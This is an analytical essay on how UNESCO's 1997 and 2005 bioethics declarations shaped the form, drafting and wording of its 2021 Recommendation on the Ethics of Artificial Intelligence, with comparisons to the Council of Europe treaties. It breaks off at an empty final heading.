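# UNESCO's bioethics declarations as a model for its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

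## The bioethics declarations and UNESCO's ethics committees

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (the Genome Declaration) in 1997, the *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (the Bioethics Declaration) in 2005 and the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (the AI Recommendation) in 2021. The two declarations count as a model for the AI Recommendation because, for all three, UNESCO tied the ethics of a fast-moving technology to human rights and turned to its standing ethics committees for advice and follow-up. Parts of the AI Recommendation also repeat the Bioethics Declaration almost word for word.

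All three are soft law, meaning international texts that states adopt but that do not bind them legally. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopts three kinds of text. A convention is a treaty, binding on the states that ratify it. In a recommendation, the General Conference sets norms and invites states to apply them by law or other steps. Recommendations are not binding, but UNESCO asks states to report on them periodically. A declaration sets out principles, needs no ratification and carries no constitutional duty to report. The rules of procedure in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) accordingly require reports on conventions and recommendations but do not cover declarations. However, Symonides and Volodin (1999) point out in *UNESCO and Human Rights* that the General Conference sometimes requests information on a declaration through a separate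 resolution attached to it, as it did in 1978 for a declaration on race.

### The Genome Declaration

Discussion of a declaration on the human genome began in 1993, during the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. Gaydarska, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *The interplay of ethics and genetic technologies in balancing the social valuation*, see that project as the main impetus. The International Bioethics Committee (IBC), UNESCO's body of independent experts, proposed the declaration, and the General Conference adopted it unanimously and by acclamation on 11 November 1997. The UN General Assembly endorsed it on 9 December 1998.

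The first of the 25 articles links the human genome to the unity of the human family and calls it, "in a symbolic sense", the heritage of humanity. Without that qualifier, the phrase could suggest that humankind owns the genome jointly, which would raise questions about patents and about a person's say over their own DNA. Article 4 uses a similar qualifier when it says that the genome "in its natural state" must not give rise to financial gains, which seems to leave room for profit from the tests and treatments that come out of genetic research.

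Article 6 prohibits discrimination on genetic grounds, whether it is intended to infringe someone's rights or only has that effect. The neighbouring articles apply the usual protections of medical research to genetics: prior assessment of risks and benefits, free and informed consent, confidentiality, and reparation for damage. They also include a protection more specific to genetics, the right to decide whether to learn the results of one's own genetic tests.

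The firmest provision is Article 11, which bars states from permitting practices contrary to human dignity, "such as reproductive cloning of human beings". Reproductive cloning means implanting a cloned embryo so that it develops into a child. Scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep the year before. The article names no other practice, but it invites states and international organisations to work together to identify others. Germ-line interventions, which would pass genetic changes on to descendants, appear only in Article 24, as an example of something that "could be" contrary to dignity. The declaration does not deal with embryo research. Because the declaration is non-binding, even Article 11 falls short of an absolute ban on reproductive cloning, as Langlois (2017) notes in *The global governance of human cloning*.

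Article 24 made the IBC responsible for following up the declaration. The committee was to spread the declaration's principles, consult affected groups, examine new questions as the technology changed and make recommendations to the General Conference. In a companion resolution, the General Conference urged governments to keep UNESCO's Director-General regularly informed of what they had done, and invited the Director-General to compile a worldwide report. This request for reports was separate from both the declaration, the first of the bioethics declarations, and UNESCO's constitutional reporting system.

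According to Gaydarska and colleagues, some critics saw the text as an exercise in pragmatic ethics that restated existing human rights principles for genetics and gave little guidance on how to use them.

In October 2003 UNESCO adopted the International Declaration on Human Genetic Data, which set more practical standards for collecting, processing, using and storing genetic data and the biological samples they come from.

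### The Bioethics Declaration

The General Conference adopted the third text, the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, by acclamation on 19 October 2005. It extends well beyond genetics to ethical issues in medicine, the life sciences and associated technologies "as applied to human beings", including their social, legal and environmental dimensions. It is addressed to states, but UNESCO also meant it to guide individuals, communities, institutions and companies.

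The 28 articles fall into five parts. Two articles set the scope and aims, fifteen (Articles 3 to 17) contain the principles, four deal with applying them, four with promoting the declaration, and three are final provisions.

Most of the early principles would be familiar to any doctor or research nurse. The interests and welfare of the individual come before the sole interest of science or society. Doctors and researchers should maximise benefit and minimise harm. Treatment and research require prior, free and informed consent, which a person can withdraw at any time without disadvantage. Researchers studying a community may also seek its agreement, but a community leader's consent can never replace the individual's. People who cannot consent get special protection. Further articles cover vulnerability, privacy, equality and non-discrimination.

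The later principles extend beyond the clinic and the laboratory to solidarity, the sharing of research benefits, future generations and the biosphere. Article 12 calls for due regard to cultural diversity but does not allow it as an excuse for infringing human rights. The main novelty was Article 14, on social responsibility and health. Under it, progress in science and technology should advance access to health care, essential medicines, food and water, and should reduce poverty and illiteracy. UN News' *UNESCO adopts Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005) reported that UNESCO singled out this principle as new. Gaydarska and colleagues add that states approved the article by consensus after developing countries insisted on its importance. The article meant that bioethics also covered who gets health care at all, in addition to the protection of patients and research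 subjects.

The wider scope came with softer wording. Under the 1997 declaration, genetic data about an identifiable person "must" be held confidential, whereas under the 2005 declaration the confidentiality of personal information "should" be respected. Langlois notes that the 2005 text is vague on the beginning and end of life and omits sex selection, gene therapy and stem cell research, on which states could not agree. These gaps are a little awkward because UN News quoted UNESCO as citing the cross-border trade in embryos and stem cells among the reasons for having a declaration. Under Article 21, however, research funded in one country and carried out in another should undergo ethical review in both, and states should act against illicit traffic in organs, tissues and genetic material.

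UNESCO relied mainly on ethics committees to put the principles into practice. Article 19 provides for independent, multidisciplinary committees that represent a range of views. They are to assess research projects involving human beings, advise on ethical problems in clinical care, assess new scientific and technological developments, help prepare guidelines, and foster public debate and education. Under Article 22, states should encourage such committees. The Genome Declaration had a similar provision, but only for committees concerned with genome research.

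### The IBC, the IGBC and COMEST

UNESCO had committees of its own well before 2005. The oldest discussed here, the IBC, was created in 1993. The Director-General appoints its 36 members, who serve as independent experts rather than government representatives. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Rules of Procedure of the International Bioethics Committee*, the committee meets at least once a year, adopts its advice by consensus, and submits it to the Director-General. The Director-General passes it to the member states, the General Conference and the Executive Board, the smaller group of states that supervises UNESCO's programme between General Conferences.

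The IBC had no statutes for its first five years. In the resolution accompanying the Genome Declaration of 1997, the General Conference called for a working group of government representatives to advise on the IBC's constitution and tasks in time for the Executive Board's 154th session. The Board adopted the IBC's statutes at that session, on 7 May 1998 (the date is from UIA's *International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO (IBC)*, an entry in a yearbook of international organisations). The statutes also created the Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee (IGBC), made up of 36 member states that the General Conference elects.

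Sources differ on when the IGBC was founded. Langlois gives 1999, but its legal basis is in the IBC's statutes of May 1998, and another committee's statutes, which the Executive Board adopted on the same day, already refer to the president of "the Intergovernmental Committee". So 1998 is the better date for its creation, and 1999 is perhaps when it started work.

The IBC gives expert advice, and the IGBC examines that advice from the governments' side and reports its views to the Director-General. According to Langlois, the IBC follows two-year work programmes, and a small working group of its members drafts a report on each topic. The group presents the draft to both committees, which hold some of their meetings jointly, and takes their comments into account in the final report. Governments therefore see the expert advice, and can object to it, before it is finished. Only the General Conference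 can adopt a standard.

Human cloning was one issue on which experts and governments disagreed. After four years of work on a possible treaty against reproductive cloning, the UN General Assembly adopted an ambiguous declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. In 2008 an IBC working group recommended that UNESCO try again with a binding convention. After a mixed reception from both committees, the group recommended only more dialogue in 2009, but in 2010 it recommended a convention or a moratorium. Langlois, who attended that year's joint meeting, reports that the United States delegation was perplexed to find the idea "back on the table". Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were, and one IBC member asked why they thought a convention premature when they had thought one timely in 2001.

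By 2011 the experts were divided as well. Some IBC members wanted to vote on the working group's statement, but the chair refused because the committee had always worked by consensus, and the matter lapsed undecided. In 2015 the IGBC was much more receptive to a renewed IBC call for a ban, but no convention followed. Governments on the IGBC have no formal veto over the IBC, but their reluctance and the consensus rule were together enough to stop it on cloning.

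The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) deals with ethical questions in science and technology outside bioethics. Its founding text, UNESCO's *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), dates from the same day as the IBC's. The Director-General appoints its 18 members after consulting academies of science and the National Commissions, which link each country's institutions to UNESCO. Members serve in a personal capacity for four years, renewable once, and come from science, engineering, law, philosophy, culture, religion or politics. Their mandate is to advise UNESCO on its programme in the ethics of science and technology, detect "the early signs of risk situations", advise decision-makers on them and promote dialogue between scientists, decision-makers and the public.

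Under COMEST's statutes, the presidents of the two bioethics committees, the IBC and the IGBC, are invited to take part in its work. Member states may attend its meetings as observers, and its reports go through the Director-General to UNESCO's governing bodies. But no elected group of governments has the standing task of examining COMEST's advice, as the IGBC does for the IBC's. This difference matters for AI because COMEST produced UNESCO's preliminary study on the subject in 2019.

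UNESCO's use of the committees has also varied between declarations. The Genome Declaration assigned follow-up to the IBC alone because the IGBC did not yet exist. In 2003 UNESCO made the two committees jointly responsible for monitoring the declaration on genetic data, partly on the basis of reports from states. The Bioethics Declaration of 2005 has the widest scope of the three but gives the committees the vaguest task, since UNESCO undertook only to seek their "help and assistance" in promoting it.

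### The AI Recommendation in outline

The General Conference adopted the AI Recommendation on 23 November 2021. With 141 numbered paragraphs, it is far longer than the declarations. It moves from general values, which serve as motivating ideals, to principles that spell them out, and then to policy areas where governments should act on both. The four values are human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

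The ten principles are:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- awareness and literacy
- multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration

The eleven policy areas are ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health.

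UNESCO declined to give a single definition of AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. It did say that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that humans should not, as a rule, cede life and death decisions to them. These limits are the closest equivalents to the 1997 provision on cloning, but they use "should" instead of "shall".

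The AI Recommendation follows the Bioethics Declaration most clearly in its aims. Both texts offer a universal framework "to guide States in the formulation of their legislation, policies or other instruments", and both describe their principles as "complementary and interrelated". Both also end by stating that nothing in them permits acts contrary to human rights and human dignity, but this is weaker evidence of borrowing because the Genome Declaration ends in much the same way and the formula goes back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Other parts carried over less directly. Consent, for example, has its own article in the Bioethics Declaration but is not among the ten AI principles, and appears under data protection and health. The AI Recommendation's preamble lists the Bioethics Declaration among its antecedents, but not the Genome Declaration.

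## Choosing the legal form

The IBC preferred declarations to treaties because states could adopt them faster, more states would agree to them, and they would be more flexible in a field where the science kept changing. Langlois gives similar reasons for the bioethics programme's preference and adds that declarations place fewer demands on governments. Langlois also cites the bioethicist Nigel Cameron's argument that declarations are more inclusive, since a convention binds only the states that join it.

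UNESCO's bioethics declarations were not always quicker to produce than its AI Recommendation, which weakens the argument about speed. The Bioethics Declaration was quick. Kirby (2005), the Australian judge who chaired its drafting group, recalled that the IBC received the task in 2004 and had to have a text ready for October 2005. But the Genome Declaration took four years from the first discussions to adoption, longer than the AI Recommendation, which took a little over three years from the first request for a study.

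Declarations won wide agreement, but partly because negotiators left out the subjects that divided states. UNESCO has not used the flexibility of declarations to revise them. Feeney (2024), in *Catching the next wave?*, contrasts this with the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for medical research, which the association amended or clarified nine times between 1964 and 2013. UNESCO responds to new genetic technology by issuing another declaration or report, which serves as a kind of revision of the earlier texts.

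### COMEST's comparison

In August 2018 UNESCO's Director-General asked COMEST for a preliminary study on the ethics of AI. A working group of COMEST members and outside experts finished it in February 2019, and the full text is in UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), which went to the General Conference that year. Most of the study covers AI's effects on education, science, culture and communication. At the end, the group compared two possible forms for a UNESCO text, a declaration and a recommendation.

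COMEST feared that a declaration would produce general, abstract principles. Governments, companies and universities had already issued many declarations on AI in 2017 and 2018 (the study cites one from the University of Montreal), and another would add little. A recommendation would take longer, but COMEST thought it worth the delay because it could contain specific proposals for governments and would come with a reporting mechanism.

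The point about crowding seems right. The Genome Declaration had few competitors in 1997, whereas many lists of AI principles already existed by 2019. The point about abstraction is weaker, because a declaration can be specific, as the 2003 declaration on genetic data showed. Unlike a recommendation, however, a declaration carries no reporting duty under UNESCO's Constitution.

COMEST named two UNESCO texts from 2017 as precedents: a declaration on ethical principles in relation to climate change and a recommendation on science and scientific researchers. It did not name the bioethics declarations. The Secretariat's covering paper cited them as evidence that UNESCO had long experience of setting ethical standards. So at this stage the bioethics declarations supported UNESCO's claim to be the right organisation for the job, but had little to do with the choice of legal form.

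### What the rules require

UNESCO's procedure for adopting a recommendation is deliberately slow. Under the 1996 edition of its rules, a proposal needs a preliminary study of its technical and legal aspects, and the Executive Board must examine it at least 90 days before the General Conference opens. The Conference then decides, by simple majority, whether to regulate the subject internationally and, if so, whether by convention or recommendation. It cannot vote on a text until its next ordinary session, normally two years later.

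The Director-General must send governments a preliminary report at least fourteen months before the second session, and their comments are due ten months before it. The Director-General must then send them a final report with one or more drafts at least seven months before the session. The Conference may also send the draft to a special committee of technical and legal experts appointed by member states.

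None of these deadlines applies to a declaration. A 1978 General Conference resolution lets the Conference set a separate timetable for each declaration, and consulting states in advance is optional.

| | Declaration | Recommendation | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Set case by case | Fixed stages across two sessions | Fixed stages across two sessions |
| Majority for adoption | No special rule | Simple majority | Two thirds |
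| Submission to national authorities | No constitutional duty | Within one year | Within one year |
| Reports by states | Only on special request | Constitutional duty | Constitutional duty |
| Binding content | No | No | Yes, for states that ratify |

The rules also allow the Conference to have a draft convention converted into a recommendation if the draft wins a simple majority but not the two thirds required for adoption.

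After the General Conference adopts a recommendation, UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) requires each state to submit the text, within a year of the end of the session, to its "competent authorities", meaning the national bodies with the power to act on it. Each state must also report on what it has done, and the Conference decides when and how. Under the 1996 rules, first reports were due two months before the next ordinary session.

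These duties are binding because the Constitution is a treaty, but the content of the recommendation is not binding. A government meets its obligations if it submits the text and reports the result, even if parliament reads the text and decides to change nothing. UNESCO (2024) drew the same distinction in an evaluation of its work on culture, noting that all member states must report on its three culture recommendations although these are not legally binding.

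Enforcement is weak even for the procedural duties. The Constitution takes away a state's vote in the General Conference if it falls too far behind on its contributions, but sets no comparable penalty for a missing report. (How many states have reported on AI is a matter for a later section.)

### The decision of 2019

The Executive Board discussed the preliminary study in April 2019. According to UNESCO's account, its members observed that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all uses of AI, and concluded that a recommendation would be timely. Many of them thought a recommendation could go beyond basic principles and strengthen governments' ability to intervene in areas such as education and culture, and that its reporting mechanism could help states build capacity and learn from one another's good practice.

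The Secretariat's paper favoured a recommendation for a different reason, arguing that a non-binding text would be more flexible and better suited to the complexity of the ethical questions. This is close to the IBC's old argument for declarations, and it gives a reason to prefer a recommendation to a convention but not to a declaration. The case for a recommendation was therefore that it was non-binding, unlike a treaty, but more demanding than a declaration.

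Board members also wanted UNESCO to avoid duplicating other organisations' work, and asked the Director-General to report on what those organisations were doing. They stressed the digital divide between rich and poor countries and the need to involve African states and experts from developing countries. They also asked for enough in-person intergovernmental meetings. Many wanted UNESCO's regular budget to pay for the work, because setting standards is one of UNESCO's statutory tasks. The Secretariat, however, expected voluntary contributions to cover part of the cost.

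UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* records that in November 2019 the General Conference instructed the Director-General to prepare an instrument "in the form of a recommendation" and to submit it in 2021. That year's ordinary session was the earliest the rules allowed.

### The hope of a later treaty

Supporters of soft law often hope that a declaration will prepare the way for a treaty. The famous example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which was followed by two binding covenants in 1966. In bioethics, reproductive cloning looked like a good candidate for a treaty because the Genome Declaration had already singled it out and many countries had banned it.

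The UN General Assembly tried to negotiate a treaty on cloning between 2001 and 2005, but states disagreed about therapeutic cloning, which uses cloned embryos as a source of stem cells and does not aim at a birth. Some states feared that banning only reproductive cloning would amount to approving therapeutic cloning. States that wanted therapeutic cloning could not accept a ban on both. The General Assembly instead adopted an ambiguous declaration in 2005.

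UNESCO took up the question in 2008, after a United Nations University report on whether human reproductive cloning was inevitable. The IBC's working group had only to judge whether scientific, ethical, social, political and legal developments justified a new international initiative. The group's argument for a treaty was that developing countries without laws on cloning needed an international standard to work from. Many participants replied that governments' positions had barely changed since 2005 and that a new negotiation would only repeat the earlier dispute.

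In 2011 the working group tried to separate the two issues in a draft statement that called for a convention or moratorium on reproductive cloning and left therapeutic cloning to national law. But by then some IBC members doubted one of the main ethical arguments against reproductive cloning, that a clone might suffer because others believe genes fix a person's life. Langlois reports that the outgoing chair told governments that consensus on a ban would always be impossible, because the underlying dispute was about the status of the early embryo. The IBC then left a few members to monitor cloning.

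The UN already had a declaration on human cloning, so another declaration was not an option and UNESCO had to choose between a treaty and no new instrument. The Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee became more open to a ban in 2015, but the International Bioethics Committee's work programme for 2016–2017 still did not mention cloning.

Langlois partly blames the committees' procedures. The consensus rule gave every IBC member a veto, and the public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. Langlois suggests workshops on national laws and exercises with a wider range of participants, which might help countries even without a treaty. These could well have improved the discussion, but they probably would not have settled the disagreement over embryos. The Genome Declaration had been adopted by acclamation because it did not mention embryo research, and a treaty on cloning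 raised the subject again.

A direct test of the declaration came in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass these changes on to their own children.

The Genome Declaration's rules on risk assessment and consent applied to He Jiankui's experiment, as did its hedged warning about germ-line interventions. The IBC had also followed up the declaration with a 2015 report urging scientists to "renounce the pursuit of spectacular experiments" that did not respect human rights. He's critics could therefore point to an agreed standard. But the declaration did not ban germ-line editing, and UNESCO had no power to inspect laboratories or punish scientists.

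In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui under Chinese law to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos, in an amendment to its criminal law that took effect in March 2021. A treaty would have helped beforehand only if China had joined and enforced it.

### The Council of Europe's treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty, the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997, seven months before UNESCO adopted the Genome Declaration. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. The Genome Declaration only warns about such interventions.

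The ban reaches far fewer countries. China, Germany and the United Kingdom are not parties to the convention. By 2016 only 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 member states had ratified its additional protocol against human cloning, according to Langlois. The treaty has also not been much easier to update than UNESCO's declarations. Feeney notes that when a Council of Europe committee re-examined Article 13 in light of genome editing, it decided that only minor clarifications were necessary.

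The Council of Europe treated its record in biomedicine as a reason for an AI treaty. In September 2019, two months before UNESCO chose a recommendation, the Council's member governments set up a committee to study a legal framework for AI. The Council's *Draft Feasibility Study* (2020) listed the Oviedo Convention among the treaties that had reconciled innovation with regulation. It noted that AI already had very many non-binding ethical frameworks. It argued that a binding response could now build on them where necessary, as had happened in biomedicine and pharmaceuticals. COMEST had also started from the large number of existing principles, but it asked for better soft law.

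The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign, so its reach extends beyond Europe. A signature alone does not bind a state to carry out the treaty. The convention needed five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and a year after opening it did not have them.

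The Council of Europe's AI treaty came three years after UNESCO's Recommendation, whereas its Oviedo Convention came before UNESCO's bioethics declarations. The Council of Europe had begun work on AI before UNESCO decided to draft the Recommendation, so the order of the two texts does not show that the Recommendation led to the treaty.

The two pairs of texts also differ in which text sets firmer limits. In bioethics, the treaty bans germ-line changes, while the declaration is less definite. In AI, the convention is legally binding but less demanding than UNESCO's recommendation on some points. The recommendation names social scoring and mass surveillance as uses to avoid, while the convention leaves each party to assess whether particular uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention also gives parties some choice over how to deal with risks from private companies.

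### Neurotechnology

UNESCO again chose a recommendation for neurotechnology, which includes devices and methods that record or alter nervous system activity, such as brain implants. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Neurotechnology is much closer to medicine than AI is, and the IBC had reported on it in 2021. A fourth declaration would have been the natural choice if UNESCO had still been modelling the legal form on its bioethics declarations.

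The AI Recommendation is probably the main reason that UNESCO chose a recommendation for neurotechnology instead of another bioethics declaration. When the Conference commissioned the neurotechnology text in 2023, states had recently adopted the AI Recommendation on schedule, including its detailed policy advice and a duty to report. The reasons for choosing a recommendation for AI also applied to neurotechnology: the field was changing quickly, a treaty would have been hard to negotiate, and governments needed more than general principles.

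## Drafting and negotiating the text

Independent experts wrote the first drafts of both the Bioethics Declaration and the AI Recommendation, and government delegates softened parts of them in the final stage. A standing committee drafted the Declaration, while UNESCO set up a new group to draft the Recommendation.

### The drafters

The IBC's drafting group, chaired by Kirby, did most of its work in 2004. The IGBC discussed the draft in January 2005, the IBC finished it that month, and government experts revised it at meetings in April and June. These stages overlapped in personnel. One American lawyer advised the IBC on behalf of the US President's Council on Bioethics, represented the United States on the IGBC and then led the US delegation in the final negotiation. A government this closely involved could press the same point several times. Academic bioethicists had less access, and one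 later criticism was that the process had excluded the mainstream of the field and that nobody had peer-reviewed the draft.

COMEST had argued for a recommendation on AI in its preliminary study, which also supplied some of the drafters' material. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) of 24 independent experts, balanced by region. The group's starting paper, UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), listed twelve principles that COMEST had distilled from existing texts and fifteen on which a UN roundtable had provisionally agreed. It also proposed three "foundational values": human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment, which most earlier lists of AI principles had neglected. The experts were free to depart from any of these principles and values.

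The pandemic forced the AHEG to work online, where it produced a first version in six weeks. Public consultation followed from June to August 2020. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the online part drew more than 800 responses, regional meetings involved more than 500 participants, and public workshops about 500. Together, these produced over 50,000 comments. The AHEG revised its text between August and early September. With more than 2,000 comments per expert to cover in about a month, the group presumably relied on summaries.

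The IBC and the IGBC had little part in drafting or negotiating the text. The starting paper cited them as evidence of UNESCO's experience, but named COMEST's work as the technical basis. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) traces the text from the AHEG through the consultation to the governments, and describes no stage involving either bioethics committee. They come up only near the end, when delegates were striking out lists of partner organisations. After asking UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for clarification, the delegates kept COMEST, the IBC and the IGBC in paragraph 138, on promoting the Recommendation.

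UNESCO's Bioethics and Ethics of Science Section supported the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) throughout its work, which may explain some of the wording the Recommendation shares with the bioethics declarations.

Without the IGBC, governments also joined the process later. In bioethics, the states on that committee commented while the experts could still change their draft. For AI, the plan allowed governments to observe the AHEG's summer meeting, but UNESCO asked for their written comments only after the experts had finished. Forty-eight states and two observers sent comments, and UNESCO's secretariat, not the AHEG, worked them into the text in January and February 2021.

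### The wording side by side

Several of the closest parallels with the Bioethics Declaration were already in the AHEG's September 2020 draft, so they did not come from the intergovernmental negotiation. The draft's aims included guiding "individuals, groups, communities, institutions and private sector companies", fostering "multidisciplinary and pluralistic dialogue", and promoting equitable access to new developments. The Bioethics Declaration states all three aims in nearly the same words, though the AHEG borrowed less directly elsewhere in the draft.

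| Subject | Bioethics Declaration | AI Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Full respect, with no definition | Linked to each person's "intrinsic and equal worth" |
| Culture and human rights | Due regard for cultural diversity, but not as a reason to infringe rights | Full consideration of customs and religious traditions, with due regard to the precedence of rights |
| Risk | One sentence promoting assessment and management | A test of proportionality, procedures for assessing risk, and a final human decision where effects may be irreversible |
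| Ethics review | Independent ethics committees | Ethical impact assessment, plus ethics committees for some health uses |
| Closing clauses | Principles read together; no support for acts against rights or dignity | Much the same, with international law and the environment added |

Neither text fully defines dignity, but the AI Recommendation comes closer. It bars harming or subordinating any person or community at any stage of an AI system's life cycle. It also addresses a concern familiar to doctors by barring the treatment of people as objects when AI systems help to care for them, particularly children, older people, people with disabilities and the ill.

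The two texts differ on what makes humans special. The preamble to the 2005 Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights opens with the "unique capacity of human beings" to reflect on their existence and to show a moral sense. The AI Recommendation notes that AI systems can perform tasks once limited to humans, and warns that in the long term they could challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency".

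The Bioethics Declaration and the AI Recommendation take similar positions on culture, but with the emphasis reversed. The Declaration gives culture "due regard", while paragraph 65 of the Recommendation gives culture "full consideration" and human rights "due regard". The Declaration's wording is firmer because it prohibits using culture against human rights. However, the Recommendation's wording includes the word "precedence", which leaves little doubt that human rights should prevail over culture.

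The provisions on risk are mostly new. Under paragraphs 25 and 26 of the AI Recommendation, anyone choosing an AI method should be able to show that it is proportionate to a legitimate aim, does not violate human rights, suits the context and rests on rigorous science. The Bioethics Declaration has no comparable test for choosing a technology, although its rules on medical research also require weighing benefit against harm.

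Ethics review changed the most between the Bioethics Declaration and the AI Recommendation. The Declaration relies on independent committees that can examine a research project before it starts. For AI, UNESCO instead made ethical impact assessment the main method, which examines a system's likely effects on people, society and the environment. Under the Recommendation, governments should create a procedure for these assessments, with outside review and public participation. The assessments should be "multidisciplinary" and "pluralistic", terms close to those the Declaration uses for its committees.

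The Recommendation keeps the bioethics declarations' ethics committee only in part of its health chapter, under which regulators should ensure that an ethical research committee reviews AI systems before clinical use, "where necessary". Elsewhere, governments should encourage organisations to consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer, which is a weaker safeguard if the officer works for the company whose product is under review. One reason for the change may be that AI developers often have no equivalent of the clinical trial, a defined project with a protocol and a starting date that a committee can approve or refuse.

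The closing clauses of the Bioethics Declaration and the AI Recommendation are similar, but the AI Recommendation's clause against misuse covers any "political, economic or social actor", which includes companies more clearly than the Bioethics Declaration's "State, group or person". It also protects states' existing rights and obligations under international law. The Bioethics Declaration has a separate article on limits to its principles. Any limit should be set by law, for purposes such as public safety or public health, and the law must be consistent with human rights. The AI Recommendation addresses limits near the front, in paragraph 11, which says that limits on human rights need a lawful basis and must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

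The Recommendation's preamble lists the Bioethics Declaration among many other texts, including ones on climate change, indigenous peoples and documentary heritage. It omits the Genome Declaration and the 2003 declaration on genetic data, as the AHEG's draft had. The Bioethics Declaration stayed in the preamble, but in June 2021 delegates moved the references to the Council of Europe's work, the OECD's AI principles and the European Union's ethics guidelines to an annex to the rapporteur's report.

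The preamble lost another link with bioethics. The AHEG had drawn attention to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on everyone's right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The adopted text cites the Universal Declaration but does not mention that article specifically.

### How governments changed the drafts

In 2005 government experts made the IBC's text less demanding in at least three ways. They replaced an article on precaution, the idea that governments should act against a serious threat before science has fully proved it, with a general sentence promoting the assessment and management of risk (Article 20). They changed "shall" to "should" in many of the principles. They also removed a clause providing for a review of the declaration after five years.

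Of these changes, the loss of the review clause may have had the longest-lasting effect. If the declaration had included a review date, UNESCO would have found it harder to keep issuing new texts instead of revising old ones. Changing "shall" to "should" made no legal difference because the text was non-binding, but it made the principles easier to treat as advice.

The 2021 negotiation was larger. Around 300 participants, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, met online. The United States had sent a delegation to negotiate the Bioethics Declaration, but it was no longer a member of UNESCO in 2021 and attended as an observer.

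Delegates covered only a small part of the text in the first five-day session, in April, even though the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had persuaded them to discuss only amendments that were important to their countries, concerned the substance and kept the non-binding text effective. The preamble and everything from paragraph 26 onwards still had to be discussed.

The chair therefore arranged informal consultations with 130 experts from 70 countries between the two formal sessions. They spent more than 40 hours over twelve days working through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs, and some paragraphs took hours. According to UNESCO, the group got through so much because many delegates withdrew amendments that nobody else supported. The formal meeting in June then approved most of the paragraphs one by one, though delegates could still reopen a point, as Russia and Iran did several times.

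Delegates disagreed about whether the text should recognise rights beyond those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They agreed to stop calling access to information and being told about algorithmic processing "rights", but kept the word for privacy. In the adopted text, people "should be fully informed" when an algorithm makes or informs a decision. The practical advice is much the same, but people who are not informed have a weaker claim to the information.

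Other changes are visible when the AHEG's draft is set beside the adopted text:

| Point | AHEG's draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of ethics | Can "powerfully shape" policy and legal norms | Can "help develop and implement" them |
| National laws | Ethical standards help in "harmonizing" them | Ethical standards help in "developing" norms |
| National AI strategies | Not to follow only national and commercial interests | To follow ethical principles |
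| Companies | States to ensure that they assume responsibilities | States to engage them so that they play their roles |
| Military use | "Weaponization" among the ethical issues | "Dual use" among the ethical issues |

The line about commercial interests is perhaps the biggest loss, because it gave a reason why governments might neglect ethics. Some delegations also worried that readers would take ethical principles as a replacement for human rights law. The chair of the AHEG assured them that the experts did not intend this, but the delegates insisted on a clear hierarchy, with human rights law as the most important source and ethics as guidance where technology moves quickly.

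The adopted text also covers ethical issues only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate", a phrase that was not in the AHEG's draft. Critics of the Bioethics Declaration had accused UNESCO of exceeding its mandate. In 2021 the delegates generally thought UNESCO was the right forum, but they cited the limits of its mandate in rejecting Iran's proposals on unilateral coercive measures (sanctions).

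Russia obtained the words "on a voluntary basis" in the paragraph that recommends the text to states. Several delegations considered the words redundant in a non-binding instrument but accepted them. When delegates turned to the paragraph on businesses, they agreed not to weaken it too much, partly because the previous paragraph already made clear that the whole text was voluntary.

Some firm provisions stayed in the text. Iran and Russia wanted to delete "precedence of human rights", and Russia also wanted to delete "local customs and religious traditions" from the same sentence. The other delegates regarded the sentence as a delicate compromise and kept both phrases. They also rejected a proposal from Russia and Iran to mention domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, because states' laws would apply anyway and the addition would weaken the text. Protection for whistle-blowers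 stayed in despite both countries' reservations.

There was strong consensus that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". Legal personality would let a system hold rights and duties in its own name, as a company does, and could allow the people behind it to pass responsibility to the machine. Japan accepted the wording but argued that states should leave the discussion open because the question might matter later. In both this rule and the 1997 provision on reproductive cloning, states agreed to rule out a specific future practice. The Bioethics Declaration has no equivalent rule.

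### The charge of vagueness

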